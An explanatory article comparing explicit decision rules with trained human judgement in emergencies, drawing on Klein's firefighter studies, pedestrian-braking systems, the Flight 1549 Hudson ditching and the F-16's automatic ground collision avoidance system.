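# Explicit decision rules and learned judgement in automated emergency responses

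## How trained people decide in an emergency, and what a machine is given instead

In an automated emergency response, a machine makes a safety decision that a person would have only seconds to make, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian or pull an aircraft out of a dive. Pilots and drivers rely on training and experience for these decisions, and they can seldom name the distance or level of risk at which they acted. Engineers have to give the machine something in place of that experience. Often they use a decision rule, a written instruction that ties a condition the system can measure to an action. The rule contains decision parameters, the numbers (such as a time, a distance or a weight) that determine when or how the system acts.

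Psychologists have studied how experienced people decide under time pressure, starting with firefighters. This research is relevant to the common claim that people, unlike machines, don't need explicit parameters.

### Recognition-primed decision

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues, working for the US Army, studied whether officers in command at fires made decisions by comparing options. They had expected officers short of time to compare only two. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that most of the time the officers said they considered just one. The study led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which a person recognises a situation as a type, thinks of one action that goes with it, and checks that action by imagining its result. In textbook decision theory, by contrast, the decision maker lists the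 options, scores each on everything that matters, and chooses the one with the highest total.

A rescue from a highway overpass shows the steps. A woman had jumped and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. From these cues the commander recognised a familiar kind of rescue, in which the victim first needs firm support, and he immediately thought of the standard tool, a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. He then imagined attaching it from behind and saw that this would strain her back. The next standard tool he thought of, a Howd strap, also goes on from the front, so he rejected it for the same reason. He tried to picture other ways of looping the strap, but none was simple enough to talk a crew through.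 Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders and which fastens from behind with one buckle. He imagined using it, saw no problem, and ordered it brought out, less than a minute after he had begun considering what to do.

The commander considered one tool at a time and chose the first that seemed good enough, without comparing it with others. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The rescue also shows that this method can miss a better option. The belt was sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell. Luckily, a ladder crew below caught her. The commander later realized that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better. Ropes were no longer commonly used for rescues, and he had not thought of using one.

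Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, later explained that recognising a situation gives a commander not only an action to take but also a sense of which goals are attainable, which cues to watch, and what should happen next. That last expectation also serves as a safety check, because if events depart from it, the commander has probably misread the situation.

### The evidence from fires

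For the 1988 study, interviewers asked 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Each officer first described the incident without interruption. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and identified 156 decision points, moments when another course of action was possible. At 127 of these, over 80 per cent, the officer had matched the situation to a type and acted on that match. At 18, under 12 per cent, the officer had compared options, and eight of these came from a single week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The remaining 11 required an improvised solution. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. By comparison, the crew that landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 had about three and a half minutes for the whole emergency.

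The 80 per cent figure includes trivial decisions. When Klein's group looked only at non-routine command decisions, recognition accounted for 58 per cent among expert fire commanders and 46 per cent among novices. Klein gives 51 per cent for teams fighting wildfires and 42 per cent for tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training. These shares are probably too low, because the coders counted a decision as analytical at any sign that someone had contrasted two options. Even so, people compare options fairly often when the decision is hard or they are new to the job.

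The interviews also relied on the officers' memories, and the officers often could not think of any alternative until the interviewers suggested one. Klein concedes he cannot rule out that they compared options without being aware of it. He and his colleagues therefore offered the model as a hypothesis. Some support has come from a method less dependent on memory. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) independently coded first-person video of incidents attended by UK fire crews, and also used it to prompt the participants' recollections. They found decision making that departed markedly from the models behind the official guidance.

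### When such judgement can be trusted

Experts who decide by recognition can still be wrong. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions they agreed must hold before an expert's intuition can be trusted. The surroundings must be regular enough that visible cues reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have practised in them for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting and the nursing of premature infants largely meet both conditions, but picking stocks does not. People cannot tell whether an intuition is sound by how confident they feel, because sound and baseless intuitions feel the same.

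Commanders can misread a fire even though fires behave in fairly regular ways. At a four-storey apartment building, a commander found fire in the laundry chute. He had seen no smoke from outside, so he assumed the fire had just started and sent crews to attack it from above. They reported that they were too late. He walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and realized that the fire had climbed the chute and was spreading along the top floor. He gave up the attack, called a second alarm and ordered search and rescue. At a house fire, another officer directed water at what looked like the center of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense,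 but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a mismatch between what he saw and how fires of that type normally behave.

Imagination can also confirm a mistake. Klein describes an Israeli general who had to judge a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course, seemed about to land, and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an innocent pilot would do this. When he couldn't, he concluded that the flight was not legitimate. The method also doesn't help when a situation fits no familiar type. At the pumping station, fire chiefs from six small towns faced a kind of oil tank fire they had never seen. According to the study, they "stumbled around for two days" and made progress largely because they brought in consultants who knew such fires.

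In *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (2015), Adam Krasuski of Poland's fire service college uses the two conditions to question commanders' own intuition. He reports that the most experienced commander in Warsaw had 1,256 hours of command, with feedback of middling quality, whereas he thinks skilled intuition requires tens of thousands of hours. He would use sensors and fire models to fill in an explicit matrix of possible situations, available decisions and outcomes, from which a machine could choose. His concern about commanders' limited practice is fair, but he overstates the hours needed. Kahneman and Klein cite 10,000 hours for chess masters and add that most skills take less. Krasuski also reports no trial of the matrix against a commander.

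Trained people also work with rules. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, a paper on UK firefighters, describes explicit procedures for routine emergencies and stated conditions for departing from them, such as to save life or stop an incident from escalating. Drilled procedures seem to hold up under pressure. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics kept up their well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, recall and overall performance declined.

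A written rule leaves out how to read the scene. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice but almost useless to a novice, because the skill lies in recognizing that the roof is about to collapse. One commander could tell by how spongy the roof felt underfoot, a feeling he could not have described to anyone who had never walked on both firm and spongy roofs. A machine needs some measurable substitute for that feeling.

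### Three ways to give a machine the decision

A car may have to decide when to brake for a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked vehicle. Engineers can write a rule, compute a table, or train a network to make this decision.

In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) built both a rule and a table for this case. Their written rule has two stages. The system first predicts where the pedestrian could be over the next moments and calculates what fraction of those positions would overlap with the car. If the fraction exceeds 0.5, the system divides the time the car needs for braking by the time left before impact. If that ratio exceeds 0.99, the car brakes as hard as it can, at up to 10 m/s². For example, if the car needs 1.2 seconds for braking and impact is 2 seconds away, the ratio is 0.6 and the car does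 not brake. When only 1.2 seconds remain, the ratio reaches 1 and the car brakes.

Anyone with the specification can read the 0.5 threshold and ask why a car should hold off at a 45 per cent chance of hitting somebody. But the threshold applies to an estimated probability, which depends on the model's assumptions about how pedestrians move. Knowing the two thresholds is therefore not enough to predict what the car will do.

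For ordinary braking, short of an emergency stop, the same team used a table, computed in advance, of how good each action would be in each situation. They divided the car's speed into 29 steps and its position in the lane into five. The pedestrian could be at any of 27 distances ahead and 11 positions across the road, moving at one of five speeds in one of seven directions. Together these give about 1.5 million situations. The team set a penalty for hitting the pedestrian, a penalty that grows as the car falls below its desired speed or drifts from the centre of the lane, and a small penalty for each intervention. An algorithm then used these penalties to calculate the value of each action in each situation, counting later consequences. On the road, it is uncertain which situation the car is in, particularly when a parked vehicle blocks the view. The car therefore keeps a probability for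 each situation, weights the stored values by those probabilities, and takes the action with the best total.

The system's braking distance follows from the costs and the model of the street, not from a rule that someone wrote down. An engineer can read the costs and look up any single entry, but no one can take in all 1.5 million, and in practice people inspect plots of a few slices. Schratter and colleagues tuned the probability that a pedestrian will emerge from behind an obstacle together with the penalties, because raising it made the car slower and safer. They were therefore using it to adjust the car's caution, although its name suggests a fact about streets that could be settled by counting.

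A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a neural network acquires from examples or by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its internal weights to collect more. The designer writes the reward. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this one, with the symbols simplified:

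r = −(αd² + β)·b − (ηv² + λ)·c

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian, b is how hard the car brakes, v is its speed, and c is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it does not. The first part penalises braking while the pedestrian is still far off. The second penalises a collision, more heavily at higher speeds. The four constants α, β, η and λ set the balance, and if it is wrong the car becomes "either too conservative or reckless". *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) adapts the formula, adding a separate penalty for stopping too early and a constant reward for every moment without either fault. *How to Brake?* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the ethics of emergency braking.

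Anyone with the training code can read the constants, such as a braking distance or the penalty for a collision. They do not appear in the finished network, where no single weight represents any of them. Someone without the code can only test the car in different situations and observe what it does. A network trained purely on recorded human driving has no such constants, and the choice of recordings shapes how it drives instead.

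Both papers say that the car must put avoiding a collision above everything else, but both give a collision a finite penalty, which enough small penalties for early braking could in principle outweigh. The number makes explicit a trade-off that the stated rule excludes. Human drivers presumably make a similar trade-off every time they pass a row of parked cars at 50 km/h, but no one asks them to quantify it.

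### Acting too often and acting too late

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention or alert when there was no real danger. In a missed or late activation, the danger was real but the system did nothing or acted too late to help. With the same sensors and prediction model, a designer who reduces one of these errors generally increases the other. If the designer lowers the 0.99 in the written rule, the car brakes sooner, but more of the pedestrians it brakes for would have stopped at the kerb anyway.

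Schratter and colleagues tested the written rule and the table, separately and together, in simulations with the car set to drive at 50 km/h. With the rule alone, the car made 24 emergency stops and still hit the pedestrian in three scenarios. With the table alone, it had no collisions and made no emergency stops, but its average speed fell from 43.5 km/h to 30.2 km/h. With the two combined, it had no collisions, made four emergency stops and averaged 32.7 km/h.

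Adjusting the thresholds would not have made the rule work in the hardest scenario, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. By the time the sensors can see the pedestrian, it is too late to stop. The car has to slow down beforehand, even though there may be nobody behind the obstacle. The table did this, but it also slowed for two pedestrians who would have passed 0.9 metres to one side, whom the written rule correctly ignored. Such gentle slowing is less of a nuisance than a full emergency stop, but it happens far more often.

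### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system does what its specification says, and validation means showing that the specification is right for the real situation. For the written rule, an engineer verifies that the brakes go on whenever both numbers pass their thresholds, and at no other time. Checking the code can't show whether the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 suit real streets, so that requires validation.

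A computed table can pass verification and still rest on a poor model. The table in the 2019 study assumes that no pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h. The car coped with a test pedestrian moving at 8 km/h, but the table has no entry for a child running at twice that speed. A learned policy is harder to verify because there is no written behaviour for each case to check it against. Engineers can verify that the network keeps within stated limits, but otherwise have to rely on testing.

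The tests also need validating. The study took its scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In all of the original scenarios, the car hits the pedestrian unless the system intervenes. Earlier researchers had pointed out that an excessively cautious system would pass such a test, even if it often braked unnecessarily. Schratter and colleagues therefore added scenarios where no braking was needed, including one with a parked obstacle and nobody behind it.

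Human judgement has no specification to verify. The two conditions that Kahneman and Klein agreed on are closer to validation, since they concern whether a person has learned from similar surroundings. Their requirements for a good algorithm include a body of similar cases and little chance that conditions will change. Rare emergencies do not satisfy either requirement well.

If designers publish the threshold at which a machine acts in an emergency, a regulator or a court can dispute it before anyone is hurt. But the threshold also commits the designers in advance to relying on whatever the sensors can measure, even in situations nobody has pictured. The officer who got his crew out of the burning house, by contrast, acted on a silence that no one had told him to listen for.

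## US Airways Flight 1549: a crew's choice in three and a half minutes

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later the crew landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Although people made this decision, it is useful to compare with automated ones because recorders captured the crew's actions almost to the second and investigators later tried the alternatives in a simulator.

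### From the geese to the river

The timeline comes from *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had 19,663 flight hours. His first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had 15,643, but only 37 in an A320. Skiles was flying when the geese struck at 15:27:11. The aircraft was then 2,818 feet (about 860 metres) above the ground and 4.5 miles from LaGuardia, heading away from it.

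About seven seconds after the impact, Sullenberger turned on the engine ignition. Three seconds later he started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot, and two seconds after that he took over the controls. He then asked Skiles for the checklist for losing both engines and told the controller that he was turning back to LaGuardia.

The controller offered runway 13 at 15:28:05. Sullenberger answered "we're unable" and added that they might end up in the Hudson. He turned down runway 31, doubted he could reach runway 4 or any other, and asked about Teterboro in New Jersey. At 15:29:03 he agreed to try it. Eight seconds later he told the passengers to brace for impact, and at 15:29:25 he told the controller "we can't do it." The controller asked which runway he would like at Teterboro, and he replied that they were going to be in the Hudson.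 The aircraft touched down 75 seconds later, at 15:30:43.

Sullenberger later told investigators that by the time he had steadied the aircraft and understood the problem, he had judged it too low, too slow and too far along its outbound heading to return to LaGuardia. Before accepting any runway, he wanted to be sure he would not land short or long, could line up and stay on the runway, and would not hit it hard enough to collapse the landing gear and start a fire. Teterboro was too far away, and only the river was "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough."

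Sullenberger considered the landing places one at a time, much as the recognition-primed decision model would predict, and gave no figures for his criteria. In his memoir, which CBS News' *NTSB* quotes, he wrote that before turning back across a densely populated area "I had to be certain we could make it." An engineer would write that criterion as a required probability of reaching the runway, just below 100 per cent.

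### A checklist for 20,000 feet

Skiles began reading the Engine Dual Failure checklist at 15:27:50. It was three pages long, and its three parts covered restarting the engines, what to do if the restart worked or failed, and preparing for a forced landing. The third step called for 300 knots, the best speed for a restart in which the oncoming air turns the engine. The aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike and was too low to gain the extra speed by diving. "We don't have that," Skiles said, and went on to the next step.

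The FAA's review of the accident's lessons, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, reports that the crew completed nine of the 15 steps in the checklist's first part and none in the other two parts. Airbus had written the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude, and had not considered a version for low altitude. At the checklist's average descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute, a crew starting from 20,000 feet has twelve and a half minutes. Sullenberger and Skiles had 212 seconds, and the first part alone includes three 30-second waits. Under the landing instructions, which they never reached, pilots should have the aircraft ready for the water before it descends through 3,000 feet, but this flight never got above 3,060 feet.

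Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh step on the printed checklist, but Sullenberger did it second, after turning on the ignition. The early start mattered because an engine's generator supplies electricity only while the engine's core turns at or above about 54 per cent of its rated speed. The left engine's core stayed above that speed until Skiles switched the engine off to try a restart, and then fell to 39 per cent. The NTSB concluded that starting the unit early kept the aircraft in its normal control mode, which protects against stalling, and that the crew would have missed this step if they had followed the printed order.

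The checklist had grown long because Airbus merged the instructions for landing on water into it in 2005, after crews in earlier accidents had found it hard to jump between procedures. At the board's hearing, a NASA researcher suggested that checklist writers could deal with the length by adding "gates", conditional steps such as "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, then go to step 27". Such a gate is a decision rule with a decision parameter, written for a person to carry out.

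Such rules help only in the emergencies that their writers foresaw. NASA researchers who reviewed voluntary incident reports in 2005 found that crews handled over 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7 per cent of the others. Pilots choose which incidents to report, and emergencies without a checklist are probably harder, so the checklists cannot explain the whole gap. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. The FAA now expects the manuals of new airliner designs to cover that case.

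### The simulator runs

In April 2009 a group from the NTSB, Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation bureau spent three days at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. They programmed simulators with the accident flight's weight, winds and flight path, and had pilots try to reach a runway after losing both engines. The pilots knew the engines would fail and, in the main series, turned towards an airport at once. They flew 20 runs, and the group discarded five because of bad data or simulator faults.

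| Runway | Valid runs with an immediate turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and the landing failed. The delay allowed for the time a real crew needs to recognise the engine failure and decide what to do.

A single run is thin evidence, and a different pilot might have managed it. But simple arithmetic also suggests that the delay is expensive. At the checklist's descent rate, the height lost is

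1,600 feet per minute × 35/60 minutes ≈ 930 feet

or a third of the height at which the geese struck. The checklist also gives a glide of up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet, so 930 feet is worth about 2.3 miles of range. In the same 35 seconds an aircraft flying at 200 knots covers nearly two nautical miles, and until it turns, it covers them in the wrong direction.

Flight data recorder readings suggest a slightly smaller loss. The aircraft first climbed a little by giving up speed, then regained most of that speed in a steep descent. At 15:28:10, 59 seconds after the impact, when Sullenberger turned down runway 13, it was flying at 210 knots, close to its initial 219, but had lost about 1,170 feet and was down to 1,650. That is an average loss of about 690 feet per 35 seconds.

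Airbus told the board that a return to runway 13 had been "technically feasible" but that the river seemed the most appropriate choice. CBS News reported this and said in its headline that Sullenberger could have made it back. That was possible only if he had turned at once, before knowing how badly the engines had failed. Even among the pilots who did turn at once, seven out of 15 did not land successfully.

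The same group tested the landing on water, starting each run 1,500 feet above the river at 200 knots. Airbus had shown that the A320's structure could withstand a ditching if it met the water at about half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of the 12 valid runs, the aircraft met the water at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft settle as it slowed. Sullenberger's landing, at 3.4 degrees, fell within the range of the other 11 runs, whose pilots had been fully briefed and were not risking their lives.

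### The pilot and the flight limits in the last seven seconds

An A320 pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. In the normal control mode, the computers also keep the aircraft within fixed limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. With the flap setting Sullenberger chose, the limit was 17.5 degrees. An aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up as it slows, which brings it closer to the limit.

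Sullenberger flew more slowly than he realized. He told investigators he had kept to the best gliding speed, about 223 knots, until he extended the flaps. The recorded speed was mostly between 185 and 193 knots in the minute after 15:29, and in the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed pilots normally select. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and overload. The difference between his account and the recording is also a reason for caution about accounts experts give from memory, like those of Klein's fire officers.

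At about 100 feet he began pulling back on the stick to raise the nose and soften the landing. Two seconds before touchdown the stick was as far back as it would go. Airbus later simulated the last 300 feet and found that over those seven seconds the control system had reduced the effect of his commands. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the limit. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, while its certification had assumed 3.5 feet per second. The impact broke open the rear fuselage, and the incoming water made the rear exits and their rafts unusable.

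The protection worked as Airbus had designed it. It let Sullenberger pull the stick all the way back at low speed without stalling, and a stall at 50 feet would probably have been much worse than a hard landing. But it also made the nose rise less than he had commanded, which neither pilot expected because Airbus's training did not cover this feature. Sullenberger had helped keep the protection on by starting the auxiliary power unit early. The board considered that a benefit and attributed the hard landing mainly to the low speed.

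Another built-in rule made the low speed harder to notice. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but terrain warnings take priority over it. During the descent the terrain system gave 15 alerts. They were accurate but useless to a crew who meant to land on the surface below, and they probably silenced the one warning that could have helped. Airbus's separate checklist for ditching with an engine running included a step to turn the terrain alerts off, but the merged checklist omitted it.

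In 2020 the European regulator amended its design rules for large aircraft. If every engine fails, pilots must now be able to raise the nose for a landing on the ground or on water without exceptional skill or strength.

### What a machine would need as numbers

An automatic system could have started its turn within a second or two, while LaGuardia was still within reach. The FAA notes that newer cockpit displays can help pilots judge which landing sites are in range, and NASA has developed a forced-landing function that ranks them. But to decide where to land on its own, a system would need numerical values for several factors that Sullenberger weighed without them.

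An automated system would first need the glide range and its margin of error. The checklist's 2.5 miles per 1,000 feet gives about seven miles from the point where the geese struck. LaGuardia was well within that range, at 4.5 miles, but only seven of the 13 immediate attempts to land there succeeded, because turning and lining up also use height. Teterboro was outside it, at about 9.5 miles, yet one of the two attempts succeeded. A little remaining thrust or a helpful wind might explain that success, but a single range figure would still have been misleading for both airports. The system would have to estimate the probability of reaching each runway, allowing for the wind, the turn and the speed the pilot or autopilot actually holds.

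Landing-site quality is harder to express. A runway has a known length and surface, but for the river a designer would have to estimate the likely number of deaths, which depends on swell, daylight, water temperature and how soon boats can arrive. The only official figure for the impact was the descent rate of 3.5 feet per second assumed in certification, and the NTSB found that neither Airbus nor the FAA had checked whether pilots could achieve it without engines. A system that relied on that figure would have rated the river as much safer than it was.

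Suppose the designer assumes that missing a runway kills all 155 people on board. In the simulator, an immediate turn to runway 13 failed two times in seven, so the expected number of deaths is 2/7 × 155, or about 44. A system that minimises expected deaths would choose the river if the expected deaths there were below 44. This leaves out people on the ground, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. The designer has to decide whether to count a pedestrian the same as a passenger, who chose to board an aircraft, and estimate how many people a crash would hit. Giving any weight to deaths on the ground strengthens the case for the river.

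The last number is the point at which to stop trying to restart the engines. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds on restarts that could not work. The engines were still burning fuel, but the geese had wrecked the compressors, and no instrument showed the crew this damage. To try restarting the left engine, Skiles had to switch it off while its core was turning at 83 per cent, which presumably lost them what little thrust it still gave. An automatic system with the same sensors could not have identified the damage either. The US Navy had demonstrated software that could identify this kind of damage on a fighter engine, and NASA had begun work on an airliner version, but both projects ended for lack of money. Without such a diagnosis, a designer could only set a time or height limit for restart attempts, and a limit that suits ruined engines would make a crew give up too early on engines that could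 recover.

### Good judgement and good fortune

In its 44 findings, listed in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, the NTSB found that choosing the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable" and that the pilots' teamwork made the impact easier to survive. But in its analysis it also wrote that the success of the ditching "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances." Visibility was good and the water was calm. The aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over the sea, which this route did not require, and about 64 people used its forward slides as rafts. The water was 5°C, cold enough to kill a swimmer by shock within three to five minutes, but ferries were working nearby and the first arrived in just under four minutes.

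The board's list of lucky circumstances also includes the crew's experience, which is odd, since airlines train and select for it. But Sullenberger's experience did not cover everything he had to do. US Airways trained its pilots for losing both engines at 25,000 feet, and the exercise always ended with an engine running again. They learned about ditching only in the classroom. Ordinary landings, though, give pilots constant feedback on how far a descending aircraft will go. By the standard that Kahneman and Klein agreed on, his sense that LaGuardia was out of reach deserved more trust than his feel for landing on water, and he had the most trouble with the landing.

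One board member, Robert Sumwalt, doubted that the crew had much choice. The board's staff classed the event as a ditching because the crew had other options and chose the water. Sumwalt replied that the captain had testified to having only one viable option, and that 75 seconds hardly left time to plan. The simulator runs partly support both views, because the runways were within reach at 15:27:11 and, judging by a single delayed run, out of reach by 15:27:46.

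Sullenberger's decision can be sound even though the outcome was lucky, because he had to choose before he knew how the landing would go. Designers who want to encode his choice know the outcome and may read too much into it. If they treated the Hudson landing as typical, they would set the expected deaths from landing an airliner on a river at zero, and the system would then choose the river over a runway it had a 99 per cent chance of reaching.

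## The F-16's automatic recovery from dives toward the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing the system in 2014. Its engineers had far more evidence than a designer who wants to encode Sullenberger's decision and has only one landing to learn from. Fighter pilots flew into the ground nearly every year, and test pilots could rehearse the recovery many times.

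In an accident known as controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a turn so hard that it drains blood from the brain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Engineers had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a conscious pilot needs it early enough to react, often while the pilot still has the dive under control. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off. Extra training did not help either. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report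 in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the accident rate. Expert intuition depends on reliable cues, and a disoriented pilot's senses give false ones.

### How the system decides

Throughout the flight, the system repeats the first four of these steps, which Griffin and colleagues describe:

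1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The recovery is always a roll until the wings are level, then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It selects an area of a stored terrain map. The area is usually a fan spreading out ahead of the aircraft. In a turn the fan leans into the turn, and in a steep dive the area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
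3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each strip. Together these points form a profile of the ground ahead.
4. It lays the predicted path over the profile. If the two touch anywhere, it orders a recovery.
5. The autopilot flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The third step errs on the side of caution by treating a peak at the edge of the fan as if it were directly ahead. The fourth step tests the recovery path because the current path would not be a useful trigger. A pilot firing at a ground target is always on a path that ends in the ground, but is safe as long as a pull-up would still clear it.

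The available reaction time is how long the pilot can still wait before starting the recovery. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) defines it as the reaction time that remains in the actual flight conditions, given an assumed recovery manoeuvre. When it reaches zero, that manoeuvre can no longer save the aircraft.

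As activation approaches, two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other until they meet. The pilot can end the recovery at any time, or pull harder than the autopilot does.

### A threshold taken from test pilots

The designers had to decide how late the system should act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled out at their own comfort threshold, rather than being asked to name a number. They then rated how anxious they had been at that moment, so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled out earlier or later than they meant to.

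Burns told Air Force Magazine that the limit was about 1.5 seconds, and that pilots "really don't want to get any closer to the ground" than that. An automatic system that acted sooner would interrupt pilots who were flying as they intended. The team therefore set it to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to save the aircraft unaided but soon enough for a computer to do so.

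This decision parameter came from trained judgement. The pilots did not use a stopwatch, and they left themselves more room when turbulence, poor visibility or a rapidly changing attitude made them unsure. Yet Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation approximated their timing. People may act well without using an explicit number, and still act consistently enough for someone else to measure one.

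Published accounts differ on where the 1.5 seconds ends. Air Force Magazine adds the words "from impact" after its quotation from Burns. Lyons and colleagues use an earlier endpoint. Their "nuisance budget" starts when a recovery would no longer seem premature to the pilot and ends when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. LeClair and colleagues also measure to the last possible recovery, which in a steep dive comes several seconds before impact.

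### One dive in numbers

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 60 degrees over flat ground, wings level, at 800 feet per second (about 474 knots). In a 5 g pull-up, roughly one g goes into countering gravity and the other four bend the flight path into an arc. The height lost before the aircraft is level is about

V²(1 − cos 60°) / 4g = 800² × 0.5 / (4 × 32.2) ≈ 2,480 feet

where V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. Until the pull-up starts, the aircraft is descending at 800 × sin 60°, or about 693 feet per second.

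| Point in the dive | Available reaction time | Height above ground | Time to impact without a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pilots pull out | 1.5 s | 3,520 ft | 5.1 s |
| Earliest automatic recovery | 0.8 s | 3,040 ft | 4.4 s |
| Latest automatic recovery | 0.25 s | 2,660 ft | 3.8 s |
| Last possible 5 g recovery | 0 s | 2,480 ft | 3.6 s |

These heights are approximate. The calculation treats the speed as constant and the pull-up as immediate, and it leaves out the safety margin above the terrain that a real system needs.

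If the pilots had waited until 1.5 seconds before impact, they would have been at 1,040 feet. Levelling off takes about 1,660 feet even at 7 g, which is what the first pilot saved by the system pulled. They would all have crashed, so the 1.5 seconds must be the time left until the last moment when recovery is possible, not until impact.

The table also assumes that the pilots and the system use the same recovery. If the pilots' 1.5 seconds were measured to the last possible 7 g pull-up, they would be pulling out at about 2,700 feet, and the system could sometimes act before they did. Lyons and colleagues report that a 5 g pull-up matches how pilots train and fly, which supports the comparison, but their definition refers to the hardest recovery the aircraft can make.

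A time threshold lets the recovery altitude vary with the dive. To keep 0.8 seconds to spare, the F-16 in this example has to start its recovery from the steep dive at 3,040 feet, but in a 15-degree dive at the same speed it can wait until about 335 feet. A fixed altitude limit set for the steep dive would interrupt every shallow attack run, and one set for the shallow dive would trigger the recovery much too late in the steep one. The F-22 nevertheless uses a preset altitude. Its programme office adopted the laboratory's recovery manoeuvre but not the terrain scanning.

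Researchers have since turned the pilots' criterion, that a recovery should be "timely and aggressive", into a formula. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, require that

minimum of |h_aircraft(t) − h_terrain(t)| = h_buffer

so the smallest gap between aircraft and terrain during the recovery must equal a chosen safety margin. A larger gap means the system acted too early. At least one control must also stay at its limit until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground. Their design does not predict a recovery path. It continuously applies a mathematical limit to the commands as the aircraft nears the ground, and it recovered a simulated F-16 from 849 of 850 random dives. But the formula makes nuisance a matter of geometry, and no pilot judged whether those recoveries felt premature.

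### Why preventing the crash comes last

Auto GCAS has three main requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues explain that when two of them conflict, the one listed first takes precedence. The system therefore goes inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions.

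Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that under "do no harm", the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed its own limits or the pilot's. Under "do not interfere", the system must let pilots fly at low level, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation.

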